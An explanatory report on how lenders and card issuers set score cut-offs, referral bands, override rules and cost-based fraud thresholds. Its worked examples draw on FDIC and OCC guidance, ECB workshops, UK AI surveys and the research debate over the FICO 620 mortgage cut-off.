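# Decision thresholds and human override rules in automated lending and fraud systems

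## How a score becomes a decision, and where people come in

Banks, card issuers and online lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default or a payment is to be fraudulent. The model produces a score, and the firm's rules turn it into a decision. A *decision threshold*, or cut-off, is the score at which the system's answer changes. A referral rule determines which cases go to an employee. An *override rule* sets when an employee may depart from the system's answer, and on whose authority.

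Much of the vocabulary comes from credit card lending. In March 2007 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks in the United States, issued a manual for its credit card examiners. Two of its chapters, *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* and *Scoring and Modeling*, define most of the lending terms. Manual approval was by then the less popular method, used mainly by banks with small portfolios or no budget for a scoring system.

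### A loan application

Suppose an applicant asks an online lender for $10,000. The lender checks her identity and collects her application form and her file from a credit bureau, a company that records people's borrowing and repayment. A model then uses these data to calculate a *score*, a number that ranks her by risk against other applicants. A traditional scorecard assigns points to each entry, such as six years with the same employer, and adds them up to get the score. Many newer models use decision trees, which split applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes trees as the main method for both credit scoring and fraud detection at 13 banks that attended workshops with the European Central Bank (ECB).

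FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, run from 300 to 850 and rank people by their likelihood of serious delinquency in the following 24 months. A higher score means a lower risk. On its own, a score of 655 means only that the applicant looks riskier than someone at 700 and safer than someone at 600.

To know how many borrowers at 655 will default, the lender needs *calibration*, meaning that the model's predicted probabilities match the rates later observed. In an FDIC example, a bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 customers at a given score will turn bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The score may still rank customers correctly, but a lender that priced its loans for a 5% failure rate faces a 25% rate.

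The lender chooses its cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the losses from extra defaults. Some lenders set two cut-offs and send everyone between them to a person. The scores between the two form the *referral band*. With cut-offs at 620 and 680, an application can take three routes:

| Score | System's result | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 680 or more | Automatic yes | Refuse anyway: a high-side override |
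| 620 to 679 | None; the case goes to a reviewer | Decide the case: no override |
| Below 620 | Automatic no | Approve anyway: a low-side override |

The applicant's score of 655 falls in the band, so her file goes to a *reviewer*, in this case an underwriter, who asks for three months of payslips and approves the loan. The outcome is whether she later repays or falls behind. Prime lenders commonly count an account as bad once it is 90 days overdue.

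A lender can also refer cases without using a band. The FDIC describes a grid that sets an application score against a credit bureau score, each with its own cut-off. The lender approves applicants who pass both and declines those who fail both. Applicants who pass only one fall in a grey area, where the lender needs a record of past losses for each combination of scores to decide well.

An *override* is a final decision by a person that differs from the one the model and its cut-off gave. In a *low-side override*, the reviewer approves someone below the cut-off, such as an applicant with a score of 600 whose missed payments turn out to be a bank's clerical error. In a *high-side override*, the reviewer refuses someone above it, such as an applicant with a score of 720 whose payslip turns out to be forged. According to the FDIC, high-side overrides generally happen when damaging information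 comes to light.

Someone has to see a case before they can override the decision. Nobody sees cases on the two automatic routes unless a spot check, a staff query or a warning elsewhere in the system diverts the application for review. The firm's routing rules therefore limit how many overrides are possible, even before any reviewer exercises judgement.

### A card payment

Now take a cardholder who spends $900 on a laptop at a website he has never used. The card issuer's model compares the purchase with his usual spending and returns a fraud score of 93 out of 100. A high score means high risk, the reverse of a FICO score. Suppose the issuer approves all payments below 70 and declines all those at 90 or above, including this one. Payments from 70 to 89 also go through, because there is no time for an analyst to review them at checkout, but each one raises an *alert*, a flag that marks a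 transaction or account for action or review. With a bank transfer, the firm can instead hold the money until someone has reviewed the transaction.

At a score of 93, the system declines the payment, locks the card, and sends an alert to the queue of a fraud analyst, the reviewer in fraud cases. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describes the same sequence at the banks the ECB met, where models run in real time and generate alerts that expert investigators follow up. The analyst calls the cardholder and, once the cardholder confirms the purchase, unlocks the card. The analyst's decision to let the flagged account go ahead is a *release*. The alert was a *false positive*, a legitimate transaction flagged as fraud. If 30 of the day's 200 alerts are real frauds, their *precision*, the share of alerts that prove to be fraud, is 15%.

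The release in this example is an override because the analyst reversed the system's block on the card. If the system had only been holding a transfer for her decision, releasing it would not have been an override, because there would have been no result to reverse.

### What counts as an override

The same distinction applies to loans in the referral band. When the system gives no result, the underwriter's decision is not an override. Some systems, however, attach a recommendation to every referred case. If the system recommends approval for scores of 650 and above, refusing an applicant who scores 655 is an override.

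Usage varies on whether approving a referred applicant counts as an override, and this can greatly affect reported figures. The FDIC's example of a low-side override is an applicant who falls outside the auto-approval range, goes to manual review and gets the loan. The approval at 655 counts under that reading. If a lender refers 30% of applicants without a recommendation and approves half of them, those approvals add 15 percentage points to its override rate under the looser definition and nothing under the stricter one. This report uses the stricter definition.

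Automatic policy rules cause a similar confusion. A lender may program its system to refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever the score. If the system refuses an applicant with a score of 720 under this rule, the result contradicts her score, but no person made a decision about her. The FDIC still lists "policy overrides", which arise from special rules for certain types of application, among the common kinds of override. Leaving automatic rules out of the override count is useful because a bad rule affects everyone who meets its condition and needs to be rewritten, while a bad override may reflect one reviewer's habits.

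The customer starts an appeal after the firm has announced its decision. The reviewer may reverse that decision, often because of new documents, and in some places the law gives the customer a right to this review. Firms do well to record these reversals separately, because customers choose whether to appeal and the appealed cases are therefore a poor sample of the system's mistakes.

When a reviewer agrees with the system, there is no override to record, and the record doesn't show how carefully she checked the file. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. For example, an analyst might confirm every block scored above 90 without reading the customer's payment history. A low number of overrides can therefore mean either that the model is good or that reviewers are inattentive.

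### How lending and fraud control differ

The FDIC measures application processing from when the application arrives to when the applicant hears the decision, and a loan referred to a person can take days of that time without much harm. The reviewer can therefore step in before the applicant has an answer. A card issuer must answer the shop within a fraction of a second, which in practice gives the model milliseconds, so people mostly step in afterwards to confirm or correct what the system has done.

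Lenders also wait longer than fraud teams to learn whether a decision was right. Cardholders usually notice a payment they did not make within days or weeks. A loan may take months or years to go bad, and the FICO score is based on a 24-month window. By the time a lender sees the full result of lowering its cut-off, the economy will have changed. The FDIC suggests that scorecards are inherently out of date when they enter service, because they rest on long histories and take time to build. It recommends comparing a model's output with other data or another method as an early check while the lender waits for results.

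A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it turns down everyone who scores below 620, it has no repayment records for that group. This gap is called *selective labels*. Lenders try to fill it with *reject inference*, which means making assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved. The FDIC describes a typical development sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants whose outcomes the modeller has to infer. Lending to refused applicants just to find out would cost too much. Low-side overrides, in which reviewers approve applicants below the cut-off, do supply real outcomes, but reviewers picked those borrowers for a reason, so they may repay more often than the others would have.

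Blocked payments leave the same gap and stay unlabelled unless someone follows them up. The fraud team has an advantage here because it can ask the cardholder. The analyst's phone call about the laptop, for example, produced a true label within minutes.

Fraud is also much rarer than default, which lowers precision. Suppose two models each catch 80% of bad cases and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, a standard few credit models come close to. The first screens a million loan applications, of which 1 in 20 would default. It flags 40,000 future defaulters and 9,500 good borrowers, a precision of about 81%. The second screens a million payments, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent. It flags 800 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, a precision of about 7%. These rates are invented, but the effect is general, so a fraud analyst can spend most of the day on innocent customers even when the model is good.

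Most loan applicants want to borrow and repay, and few of them probe the lender's cut-off. The FDIC attributes the decay of credit scores to economic change, demographic shifts and entry into new markets. A fraudster, by contrast, can send small test payments to find out what gets through, then keep the next theft just under the threshold. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops lets a model keep learning after deployment, so a new tactic is likely to keep working until staff retrain the model, add a rule or move the threshold. Some loan applicants are adversaries too, and banks in the same workshops also use fraud models against loan fraud.

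### How much runs without a person

Figures on the extent of automation measure different things. The highest comes from Upstart, an American online marketplace that arranges loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Upstart (2026) reported that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated, down from 92% a year earlier. In November Upstart again put the share at more than 90%, for a quarter with a record 574,089 loans.

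Upstart's 91% is a share of loans made, so it excludes refused applicants. In the second quarter, only 19.7% of the rate inquiries that Upstart judged legitimate led to a loan. The rest ended in a refusal or with the customer going elsewhere, and the 91% does not show how many of those refusals a person saw. For car loans and home equity lines, the figure covers automation only up to approval, because some steps before funding require human action. It excludes Cash Line, the company's revolving credit product. The definition also refers to human involvement required by Upstart, which would not capture work by a partner bank's own staff. Within those limits, the figure is good evidence that one large personal-loan business approves most of its borrowers without a reviewer of its own.

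European banks describe a more cautious practice. According to the ECB, AI models at the workshop banks support human credit decisions, except for small retail loans. The ECB writes in one place that banks "sometimes" automate these and in another that they "often" do, and it doesn't give the share of loans. It also describes human involvement loosely. At some banks, the human in the loop only explains the credit decision to customers who ask. Every bank kept people involved in fraud detection, but at some this meant oversight after the event, for instance when a client complained. A bank could fit that description even if its system blocked every suspect payment without a person reviewing it first. The banks reported all this themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

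The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. It covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even with planned deployments included, fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes or initiating payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the survey drew 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses.

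These percentages are consistent with Upstart's. An ordinary scorecard that refuses loans automatically is not an agent, so a firm can supervise its agents closely and still automate most of its lending decisions. Counts of systems also don't measure the share of decisions that are automated. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms described 55% of their AI uses as involving some automated decision-making and only 2% as fully autonomous, but a scoring model that handles a million applications a year counts as one use.

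## Setting the cut-off for a loan

A lender that automates its approvals applies a single cut-off to thousands of applicants whose files nobody will read. It can set the cut-off at the level of risk where it expects to break even on a loan, then approve every applicant who is less risky.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that an applicant defaults, *G* the lender's gain if she repays and *L* its loss if she defaults. Refusing her earns nothing. Approving her is therefore worthwhile as long as

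(1 − p) × G > p × L

which rearranges to

p < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, the default probability at which approving and refusing have the same expected value.

Suppose the lender makes $600 on a loan that the borrower repays, after funding and running costs, and loses $5,400 on one that defaults, after whatever its collectors recover. The break-even probability of default is 600 / (600 + 5,400), or 10%. At that point nine borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and the nine gains of $600 exactly cover the one loss.

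To turn those odds into a cut-off, the lender needs to know what its scores mean. Say that on its own scorecard 600 means odds of 30 to 1, and every 20 points double the odds. A score of 620 then means 60 to 1 and 580 means 15 to 1. In general:

odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600) / 20)

Setting the odds to 9 gives a score of 600 + 20 × log₂(9/30), or about 565. The lender approves applicants who score 565 or above.

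The score supplies only one of the three quantities in the rule. According to the FDIC, credit scores are good at predicting the probability of default but generally not the size of the loss, so the lender has to estimate *L* separately. If collectors recover less and the loss rises to $6,600, for example, the break-even probability falls to 8.3%, or odds of 11 to 1, and the cut-off rises to 571.

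The FDIC notes that managers often consider marketing and customer service expenses when they set a cut-off. Customer service reduces *G*, because only approved customers need it. Money already spent on advertising shouldn't affect the cut-off, because it is gone whether or not the lender approves the next applicant, though advertising costs are relevant to whether to offer the product.

### When the odds drift

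The cut-off of 565 is based on how scores and defaults were related when the modeller measured them. Suppose unemployment rises and the odds of repayment at every score halve. An applicant at 565 now has odds of 4.5 to 1, a default probability of about 18%. Weighted by probability, the lender's gain if she repays is about $490 and its loss if she defaults is about $980, so it loses about $490 on average on each loan it approves at the cut-off.

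Since 20 points double the odds, the lender must raise the cut-off by 20 points, to 585, so that applicants at the cut-off again have odds of 9 to 1. Alternatively, it can recalibrate by subtracting 20 points from every score and leave the cut-off at 565. The FDIC describes recalibrations of this sort, which let a bank keep its cut-off and still get the same quality of customer. If the lender's modellers rescaled the scores and its credit managers also raised the cut-off, the lender would correct twice and refuse profitable applicants between 585 and 605 on the old scale.

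The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave examiners a similar example in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). The odds at a score of 200 fall from 60:1 to 30:1, and the whole curve moves down in parallel. Model developers often call such a model valid because it still ranks applicants in the right order, but a lender that left its cut-off unchanged for that reason would go on losing money.

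The OCC's example also includes a curve that has become flatter as well as lower. The model then ranks applicants less well. Suppose it now takes 40 points to double the odds, and that the new curve happens to pass through 9 to 1 at 585:

| Score | Original odds | After a parallel shift | After flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 565 | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 585 | 18 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
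| 605 | 36 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 625 | 72 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

The best cut-off is 585 in both cases, but the expected profits differ. After the parallel shift, the lender expects to make $438 on an applicant at 625. With the flatter curve it expects $284, because more bad borrowers now score well. More good borrowers also score badly, so the applicants refused at 565 include more who would have repaid. Moving the cut-off doesn't help the lender tell good borrowers from bad ones. If the curve became completely flat, every score would carry the same odds, and the lender could do no better than approve everyone or no one.

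A lender whose curve flattens therefore needs better data or a new model, although the OCC does not say that every flattening justifies a new model. It tells banks to weigh the losses from extra bad accounts against the cost of a new scorecard, given their appetite for risk and the volume of business they want. The FDIC calls managing the cut-off one of the most common responses to a deteriorating model, and often the easiest, so a lender may be tempted to keep raising the cut-off when the problem is that the model ranks applicants poorly.

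To see which problem it has, a lender can compare the actual default rate in each score interval with the rate it expected. It can also track the gap between the average scores of its good and bad accounts, which the FDIC calls a divergence statistic. A shrinking gap suggests the model is separating good accounts from bad ones less well.

Losses can also rise when the curve hasn't moved. The OCC reported that banks mailing out credit offers often suffered far higher losses than they had projected, even though borrowers in each score range performed almost exactly as predicted. This happened because people with weaker scores accepted the offers more often than expected, and people with stronger scores less often. Such a lender has more borrowers near its cut-off, but each is as good a risk as before, so the break-even score doesn't change.

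According to the OCC, it normally takes up to 18 to 24 months for the quality of newly accepted borrowers to become apparent. If the lender in the example writes 100 loans a month at a score of 565 and takes 18 months to notice that the odds have halved, those loans alone will cost it about $880,000. The OCC recommends reports on the mix of incoming applicants as an early warning. These reports show whether the applicants have changed, but not whether a downturn is making the same kinds of people default more often.

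### Choices beyond break-even

Many lenders also set a target for the loss rate of the whole portfolio. This target applies to the average across all approved applicants, whereas the break-even rule applies to the last one approved. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants at each of five scores: 565, 585, 605, 625 and 645. On the original odds, 10% of those at 565 would default, but the average over all five groups is only 4%. If the board wants an average of 2%, the lender has to refuse everyone at 565 and 585. It would only have broken even on the applicants at 565, but it would have expected to make $284 on each applicant at 585, so meeting the target costs $284,000 in expected profit.

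A bank may have good reasons to set its cut-off above break-even, such as thin capital or investors who might react badly to a high loss rate. It may also approve loans below break-even to gain customers who will later buy other products. In that case the lender should estimate the future profit explicitly and include it in *G*, because without an estimate "strategic growth" can be used to justify any cut-off.

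The interest rate also affects the cut-off. If the lender raises its rate so that a good loan earns $900, the break-even probability becomes 900 / 6,300, or 14.3%, and the cut-off falls to about 554. That optimistically assumes the same people still apply and still repay. Safer applicants can find a cheaper loan elsewhere, and those who stay have higher payments. Doubling the size of the loan at the original rate roughly doubles both *G* and *L*, so the break-even probability stays at about 10%, but *p* may rise because a larger debt is harder to repay.

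If the odds or the economics differ between groups of customers, a single cut-off will be wrong for some of them. Suppose applicants who come through car dealers default at twice the odds of branch customers with the same score. If the branch cut-off is 565, theirs should be 585. The FDIC says that cut-offs tailored to particular populations let a bank approve more people without lowering the quality of its loans. But each segment needs enough past defaults to support its own estimate, and the lender must check how separate cut-offs affect legally protected groups. The OCC warns against applying a scorecard to loans beyond those it was built for, such as using a small-business model developed on loans below $250,000 to score applicants for $1 million.

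A lender that uses two scores applies the break-even rule to each combination of scores. In the grid of application and credit bureau scores described earlier, 7% of borrowers who pass on the application score but fail on the bureau score might default, compared with 13% of those with the opposite results. If the break-even probability is 10%, the lender should approve the first group and refuse the second. It can then redraw both cut-offs to follow the loss rates in the grid.

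Adding a second score makes the first one harder to check later. The OCC gives the example of a card issuer that combines a credit score with a score predicting who will carry a large balance from month to month. The issuer turns down some people with excellent credit who pay in full every month, and accepts some with weak credit who are likely to borrow heavily. Anyone who later plots defaults against the credit score alone will be using a skewed sample of borrowers, so the OCC advises analysing the two scores jointly.

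Other limits, such as the length of a loan, also act as cut-offs, and an applicant can be close to several of them at once. The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners, calls this *risk layering*. Its example is a 72-month car loan for 110% of the car's value, made to a subprime borrower whose income nobody has verified. Each feature may be within policy while the combination is far too risky. Some banks respond with tiered limits, for example allowing 72 months on loans below 90% of the car's value and no more than 60 months above that.

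Lenders may also add a safety margin because their estimates are uncertain. The margin is useful mainly because a model that underestimates default risk does so for thousands of borrowers at once, probably in a recession, when the bank can least afford the losses. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. If the true default probability at the cut-off is equally likely to be 7% or 13%, the lender still breaks even on average. A lender that wants to break even when defaults run a fifth above the model's prediction should set the cut-off at a predicted default probability of 8.3%, which corresponds to a score of 571. Stating the margin separately, as six points on top of 565, helps prevent anyone from later adding a second margin for the same risk.

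### Testing a cut-off

A lender can test a stricter cut-off with the records it already has. If its current cut-off is a score of 565, it can find out what 585 would have done by adding up the profits and losses on loans to borrowers who scored between 565 and 584. It can't test a looser cut-off this way, because it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. A lender may therefore never discover that its cut-off is too strict, although it will find out from its losses if the cut-off is too loose.

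The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off. A computer should draw the sample before anyone reads the files. If underwriters can remove cases they dislike, the results will reflect their selections rather than applicants below the cut-off in general. The loans should have the same terms as ordinary ones, and the lender should mark them in its records so that nobody mistakes them for low-side overrides.

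Cost is a strong objection to sampling people far below the cut-off, but a much weaker one near it, because the expected loss at break-even is zero by definition. In the example, an applicant who scores 555 has odds of about 6.4 to 1, and approving her costs the lender about $215 on average, so a test with 400 such applicants would cost about $86,000.

If the model is right and 13.6% of them default, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 17%, which is just enough to support the existing cut-off. With 100 loans, the interval would run from about 7% to 20%, too wide to show whether the cut-off is right. The test could also show that the model is wrong. If the true default rate at 555 is 8%, the lender is giving up $120 on every applicant it refuses at that score, or $600,000 a year if there are 5,000 such applicants.

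Many lenders run *champion and challenger* tests. The OCC's handbook defines the champion as the strategy in current use, applied to most accounts, and a challenger as an alternative that the bank tries on a smaller group at the same time. Here the champion would be a cut-off of 565 and the challenger a cut-off of 555, and a computer would assign applicants to one or the other at random. Running both at once lets the lender separate the effect of the new cut-off from that of the economy, which it could not do if it lowered the cut-off in January and compared the results with last year's.

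The two strategies differ only in how they treat applicants who score between 555 and 564, so those are the loans to examine. Comparing overall default rates would be misleading. The challenger accepts riskier applicants, so its default rate will almost certainly be higher, but it may still earn more.

The OCC advises banks to forecast a test's results and investigate large departures from the forecast. It also advises limiting the size of tests, for example to 5% of new loans for a new product channel. Its warning about fair lending also applies to tests, because they treat some consumers better than others. Random assignment across everyone in the score range is easier to defend than hand-picking one branch or neighbourhood.

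When a lender won't make any loans below its cut-off, it has to rely on reject inference. One simple method is to plot odds against scores for approved borrowers and extend the curve to lower scores. In the example, this gives odds of 6.4 to 1 at a score of 555. The estimate assumes that the curve continues in the same way below the cut-off, which the lender can't check because it has no repayment data there.

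Another approach assumes that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same score. That assumption fails when the lender's staff acted on something the score left out. Suppose underwriters approved 50 of the 1,000 applicants who scored 555 because those 50 had large savings, and two of them defaulted. Applying that 4% rate to the other 950 would make a cut-off of 555 look very profitable, though those applicants may have had no savings. More elaborate statistics can't supply the missing outcomes, so a lender should treat reject inference as a reason to run a small test, not as a substitute for one.

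### The 620 score in American mortgages

These tests rely on the assumption that the lender treats applicants on both sides of a cut-off alike, except for the decision itself. The history of FICO score 620 shows that this assumption can fail badly.

In the United States, mortgage lenders often sell their loans. The largest buyers are the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Other firms also *securitize* loans, meaning that they package them and sell investors the right to the payments. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) asked whether securitization made lenders careless, since a lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower. Borrowers with credit scores of 619 and 620 are almost identical, but they argued that investors followed a rule of thumb that made loans at 620 easier to sell. They compared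 securitized subprime loans around this threshold and found more defaults among the loans that were easier to sell.

One study concluded that securitization had weakened screening, but only for loans where *soft information* mattered. Soft information is what a lender learns by looking into a borrower's circumstances that doesn't appear in the standard data.

*Securitization and Moral Hazard*, a working paper Bubb and Kaufman revised in 2011, accepted that lenders behaved differently at 620 but disputed the reason. Bubb and Kaufman traced the number to guidance that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae sent lenders in the 1990s. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give borrowers above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae issued similar instructions in 1997. Neither company refused to buy loans below 620. Both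 also built the thresholds into their underwriting software, which was more likely to recommend approval for a borrower at 620 than for a similar one at 619. A borrower without that recommendation usually faced a manual review.

Bubb and Kaufman explain the rule with a simple model. A review has a fixed cost, *c*, as a fraction of the loan, and it exposes a future defaulter with probability *s*. If a fraction *x* of borrowers at some score would repay, a review saves the lender (1 − x) × s of the loan on average, so it is worth doing only when *x* is below 1 − c/s. If a review costs 1% of the loan and catches a quarter of defaulters, the lender should review everyone whose chance of repaying is below 96%. About 4% of loans just above that line go bad. Reviews remove a quarter of the defaulters just below it, so only about 3% of those loans go bad, even though the borrowers have slightly worse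 scores.

The data followed this pattern. Among mortgages from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate (the share of borrowers who fell at least 61 days behind within three years) jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of 23.2%. At 660 it jumped by 2.1 points from 15.3%. The share of loans that lenders sold barely changed at either score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that easier sales caused the jumps. The number of *jumbo* loans, which are too large for the two companies to buy, rose from 1,530 at a score of 619 to 3,238 at 620, and their default rate jumped by 3.4 points.

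Keys and his colleagues had pointed to laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which they said affected defaults at 620 only by making loans harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws also restricted lending practices directly, and they found no effect on the share of loans sold. Keys and his colleagues also objected that Bubb and Kaufman's working paper mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private firms would. Bubb and Kaufman found that at least 18% of the smaller loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, and that lenders still used the cut-offs in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down.

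In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig used data that included loans banks had kept. They again reported that securitization affected screening, this time in subprime loans with little documentation, and argued that the effect came partly from how quickly lenders could sell a loan. In *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), the journal version of their paper, Bubb and Kaufman maintained that these cut-offs cannot reveal the effect of securitization on underwriting.

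Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on the origin of the rule, because the letters of the 1990s addressed lenders directly and the jumps appear where loan sales hardly change. Securitization may still have affected screening, but the jump at 620 is poor evidence that it did. More useful for anyone setting a cut-off, both sides agree that lenders looked harder at applicants on one side of a line than at nearly identical applicants on the other, and that this changed both how many loans they made and how those loans performed.

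A lender that plotted its own defaults by score would therefore have found that borrowers at 619 defaulted less often than borrowers at 620. The loans at 619 did better because someone had checked them, so their record would not show that the lender could safely approve everyone at 619 automatically, without that check. Before lowering a cut-off because past loans below it did well, a lender needs to know how those borrowers were approved.

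The jumbo figures also suggest that the extra scrutiny did more than screen out future defaulters. Lenders made less than half as many loans at 619 as at 620. If default rates resembled those for smaller loans, turning away only future defaulters would have cut the number by about a quarter at most. Either lenders refused many people who would have repaid, or many applicants gave up or went elsewhere.

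According to Bubb and Kaufman, Fannie Mae set no minimum score before 2008. By 2025 it required at least 620 for loans that went through Desktop Underwriter, its automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed that minimum for new loan files created on or after 16 November 2025. For joint borrowers, the minimum had applied to their average score. Desktop Underwriter now decides whether a loan is eligible through its own analysis of several risk factors. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* describes the change as in line with an earlier one by Freddie Mac.

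Fannie Mae now applies its cut-off to the system's overall estimate of risk. An applicant with a credit score of 619, large savings and a small loan can pass, while one with a score of 640 can fail because of several other weaknesses. Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* reported that Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called the change a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting". Lenders and other loan buyers can keep stricter rules than Fannie Mae's. Pennymac adopted the change with its own exceptions in *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*, a notice to the lenders whose loans it buys.

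## Setting thresholds for fraud alerts and blocks

A fraud team weighs its errors much as a lender does, but the amount at risk varies by payment, and the team can do more than approve or block each one.

### How many alerts to accept

In the earlier example, a model screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and catches 80% of the frauds. If it flags 0.5% of legitimate payments instead of 1%, the card issuer gets 800 true alerts and 4,995 false ones. Precision rises from about 7% to about 14%, and 200 frauds still go through.

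With a higher threshold, the issuer might catch only 60% of the frauds but flag just 0.1% of the legitimate payments. It would then have 600 true alerts and 999 false ones, and its precision would rise to 38%. The choice between the thresholds depends on the payments that only the lower one flags, which are 200 frauds and 3,996 legitimate payments. If the average fraud costs $200 and each false alert costs $10, the lower threshold prevents another $40,000 of fraud at an added cost of $39,960. The issuer roughly breaks even on these extra alerts, although fewer than 5% of them are fraud.

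Fraud in Europe is rarer still when measured by value. A joint report by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the ECB, summarised by the EBA (2025), put it at around 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, or €1 in every €50,000. That average covers all kinds of payment, so it isn't directly comparable with a count of card purchases. At that rate, a system that wrongly stopped 0.5% of the money passing through it would stop about 250 times as much legitimate money as there was fraud.

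Some teams set a limit on false positives instead of estimating costs. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) did this with synthetic data modelled on a real bank's account applications. They chose a threshold of 0.051 so that the model would flag 5% of legitimate applicants, and it caught 57.9% of the fraudulent ones. If 1 applicant in 100 were a fraudster, about 10% of the flagged applications would be fraudulent.

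As Alves and colleagues note, a limit of this kind implies a view of how the costs of missed fraud and wrongful refusals compare. If the model's scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.051 would suit a bank for which a missed fraud costs about 19 times as much as a wrongful refusal. A bank that puts the ratio at 5 or 50 should choose a different limit.

### A threshold that depends on the amount

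Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *A* the amount the issuer loses if it allows a fraud, and *c* the cost of blocking a legitimate payment. Allowing the payment costs p × A on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c. By the lender's break-even reasoning, the issuer should block when

p > c / (A + c)

Here *A* differs for every payment, so the threshold does too. The table shows the threshold when a wrongful block costs a flat $10 and when it costs $10 plus 2% of the payment.

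| Payment | Threshold if c is $10 | Threshold if c is $10 plus 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| $200 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 2.2% |

With a flat cost *c* for blocking an honest payment, the issuer would block a $5,000 payment even if 499 out of 500 such payments were honest. This is implausible because a flat cost implies that customers are no more upset when they can't pay for a holiday than when they can't pay for lunch. If *c* grows with the payment, the threshold never falls below about 2%.

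*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020), by researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere, derives a threshold for each bank transfer from the costs of that transfer. The researchers also trained models to minimise those costs directly, and their experiments suggested that firms could reduce fraud losses this way.

*Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) assigns every alert the same investigation cost, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. An alert is then worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeds c / A, where c is the investigation cost and A is the payment amount. If an investigation costs $10, the threshold for a $50 payment is 20%, and no payment under $10 is worth an alert.

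Both formulas handle small payments poorly. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that a system that considers only the transaction's value may miss the early frauds on a stolen card. If a thief tests a card with a $2 purchase, the formulas set the threshold at 83%. But if he would go on to take another $600, the issuer stands to lose $602, and the threshold should be 1.6%.

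A thief can also split a large theft into small payments. At a fraud probability of 5%, the issuer would block one payment of $1,000 but allow twenty payments of $50. To prevent this, the issuer can set *A* to the card's recent spending at risk plus the amount it expects the thief to take next.

### What changes the costs

The formula only works if *p* is a real probability. Fraud modellers often discard most of the legitimate payments before training, because a model learns little from a sample with so few frauds. If they keep 1 legitimate payment in 100, the model's odds of fraud will be 100 times too high, and a raw output of 50% will correspond to a true probability of about 1%. An issuer that compared the raw output with the 16.7% threshold would block a $50 payment that was about 99% likely to be legitimate.

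The value of *A* depends on who bears the loss. If card scheme rules make the shop's bank pay for a fraud, the cardholder's bank may lose almost nothing, and under the formula it would allow nearly every payment. The theft still happens, so a threshold that suits one firm can be bad for the payment system. Recoveries also lower *A*. If a bank usually gets back half of a stolen $1,000 transfer, *A* falls to $500 and the threshold doubles to 2%.

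The cost of a wrongful block, *c*, is higher if some blocked customers leave. Suppose 2% of wrongly blocked customers close their accounts, and each would have brought in $500 of future profit. That adds an average of $10 to *c*, which raises the threshold for a $50 payment from 16.7% to 28.6%. Few firms can measure this loss well, because customers who start using another card don't usually explain why.

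### Milder responses than a block

An issuer that can only allow or block a payment has one threshold. If it can also ask the customer for more proof of identity, or hold the payment while an analyst looks at it, it needs a threshold between each pair of neighbouring responses. Here is an invented example for a $1,000 bank transfer:

| Response | Cost if honest | Cost if fraudulent | Cheapest when *p* is |
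|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0 | $1,000 | Below 0.14% |
| Ask for more authentication | $1 | $301 | 0.14% to 2.8% |
| Hold for review | $8 | $58 | 2.8% to 36% |
| Block | $40 | $0 | Above 36% |

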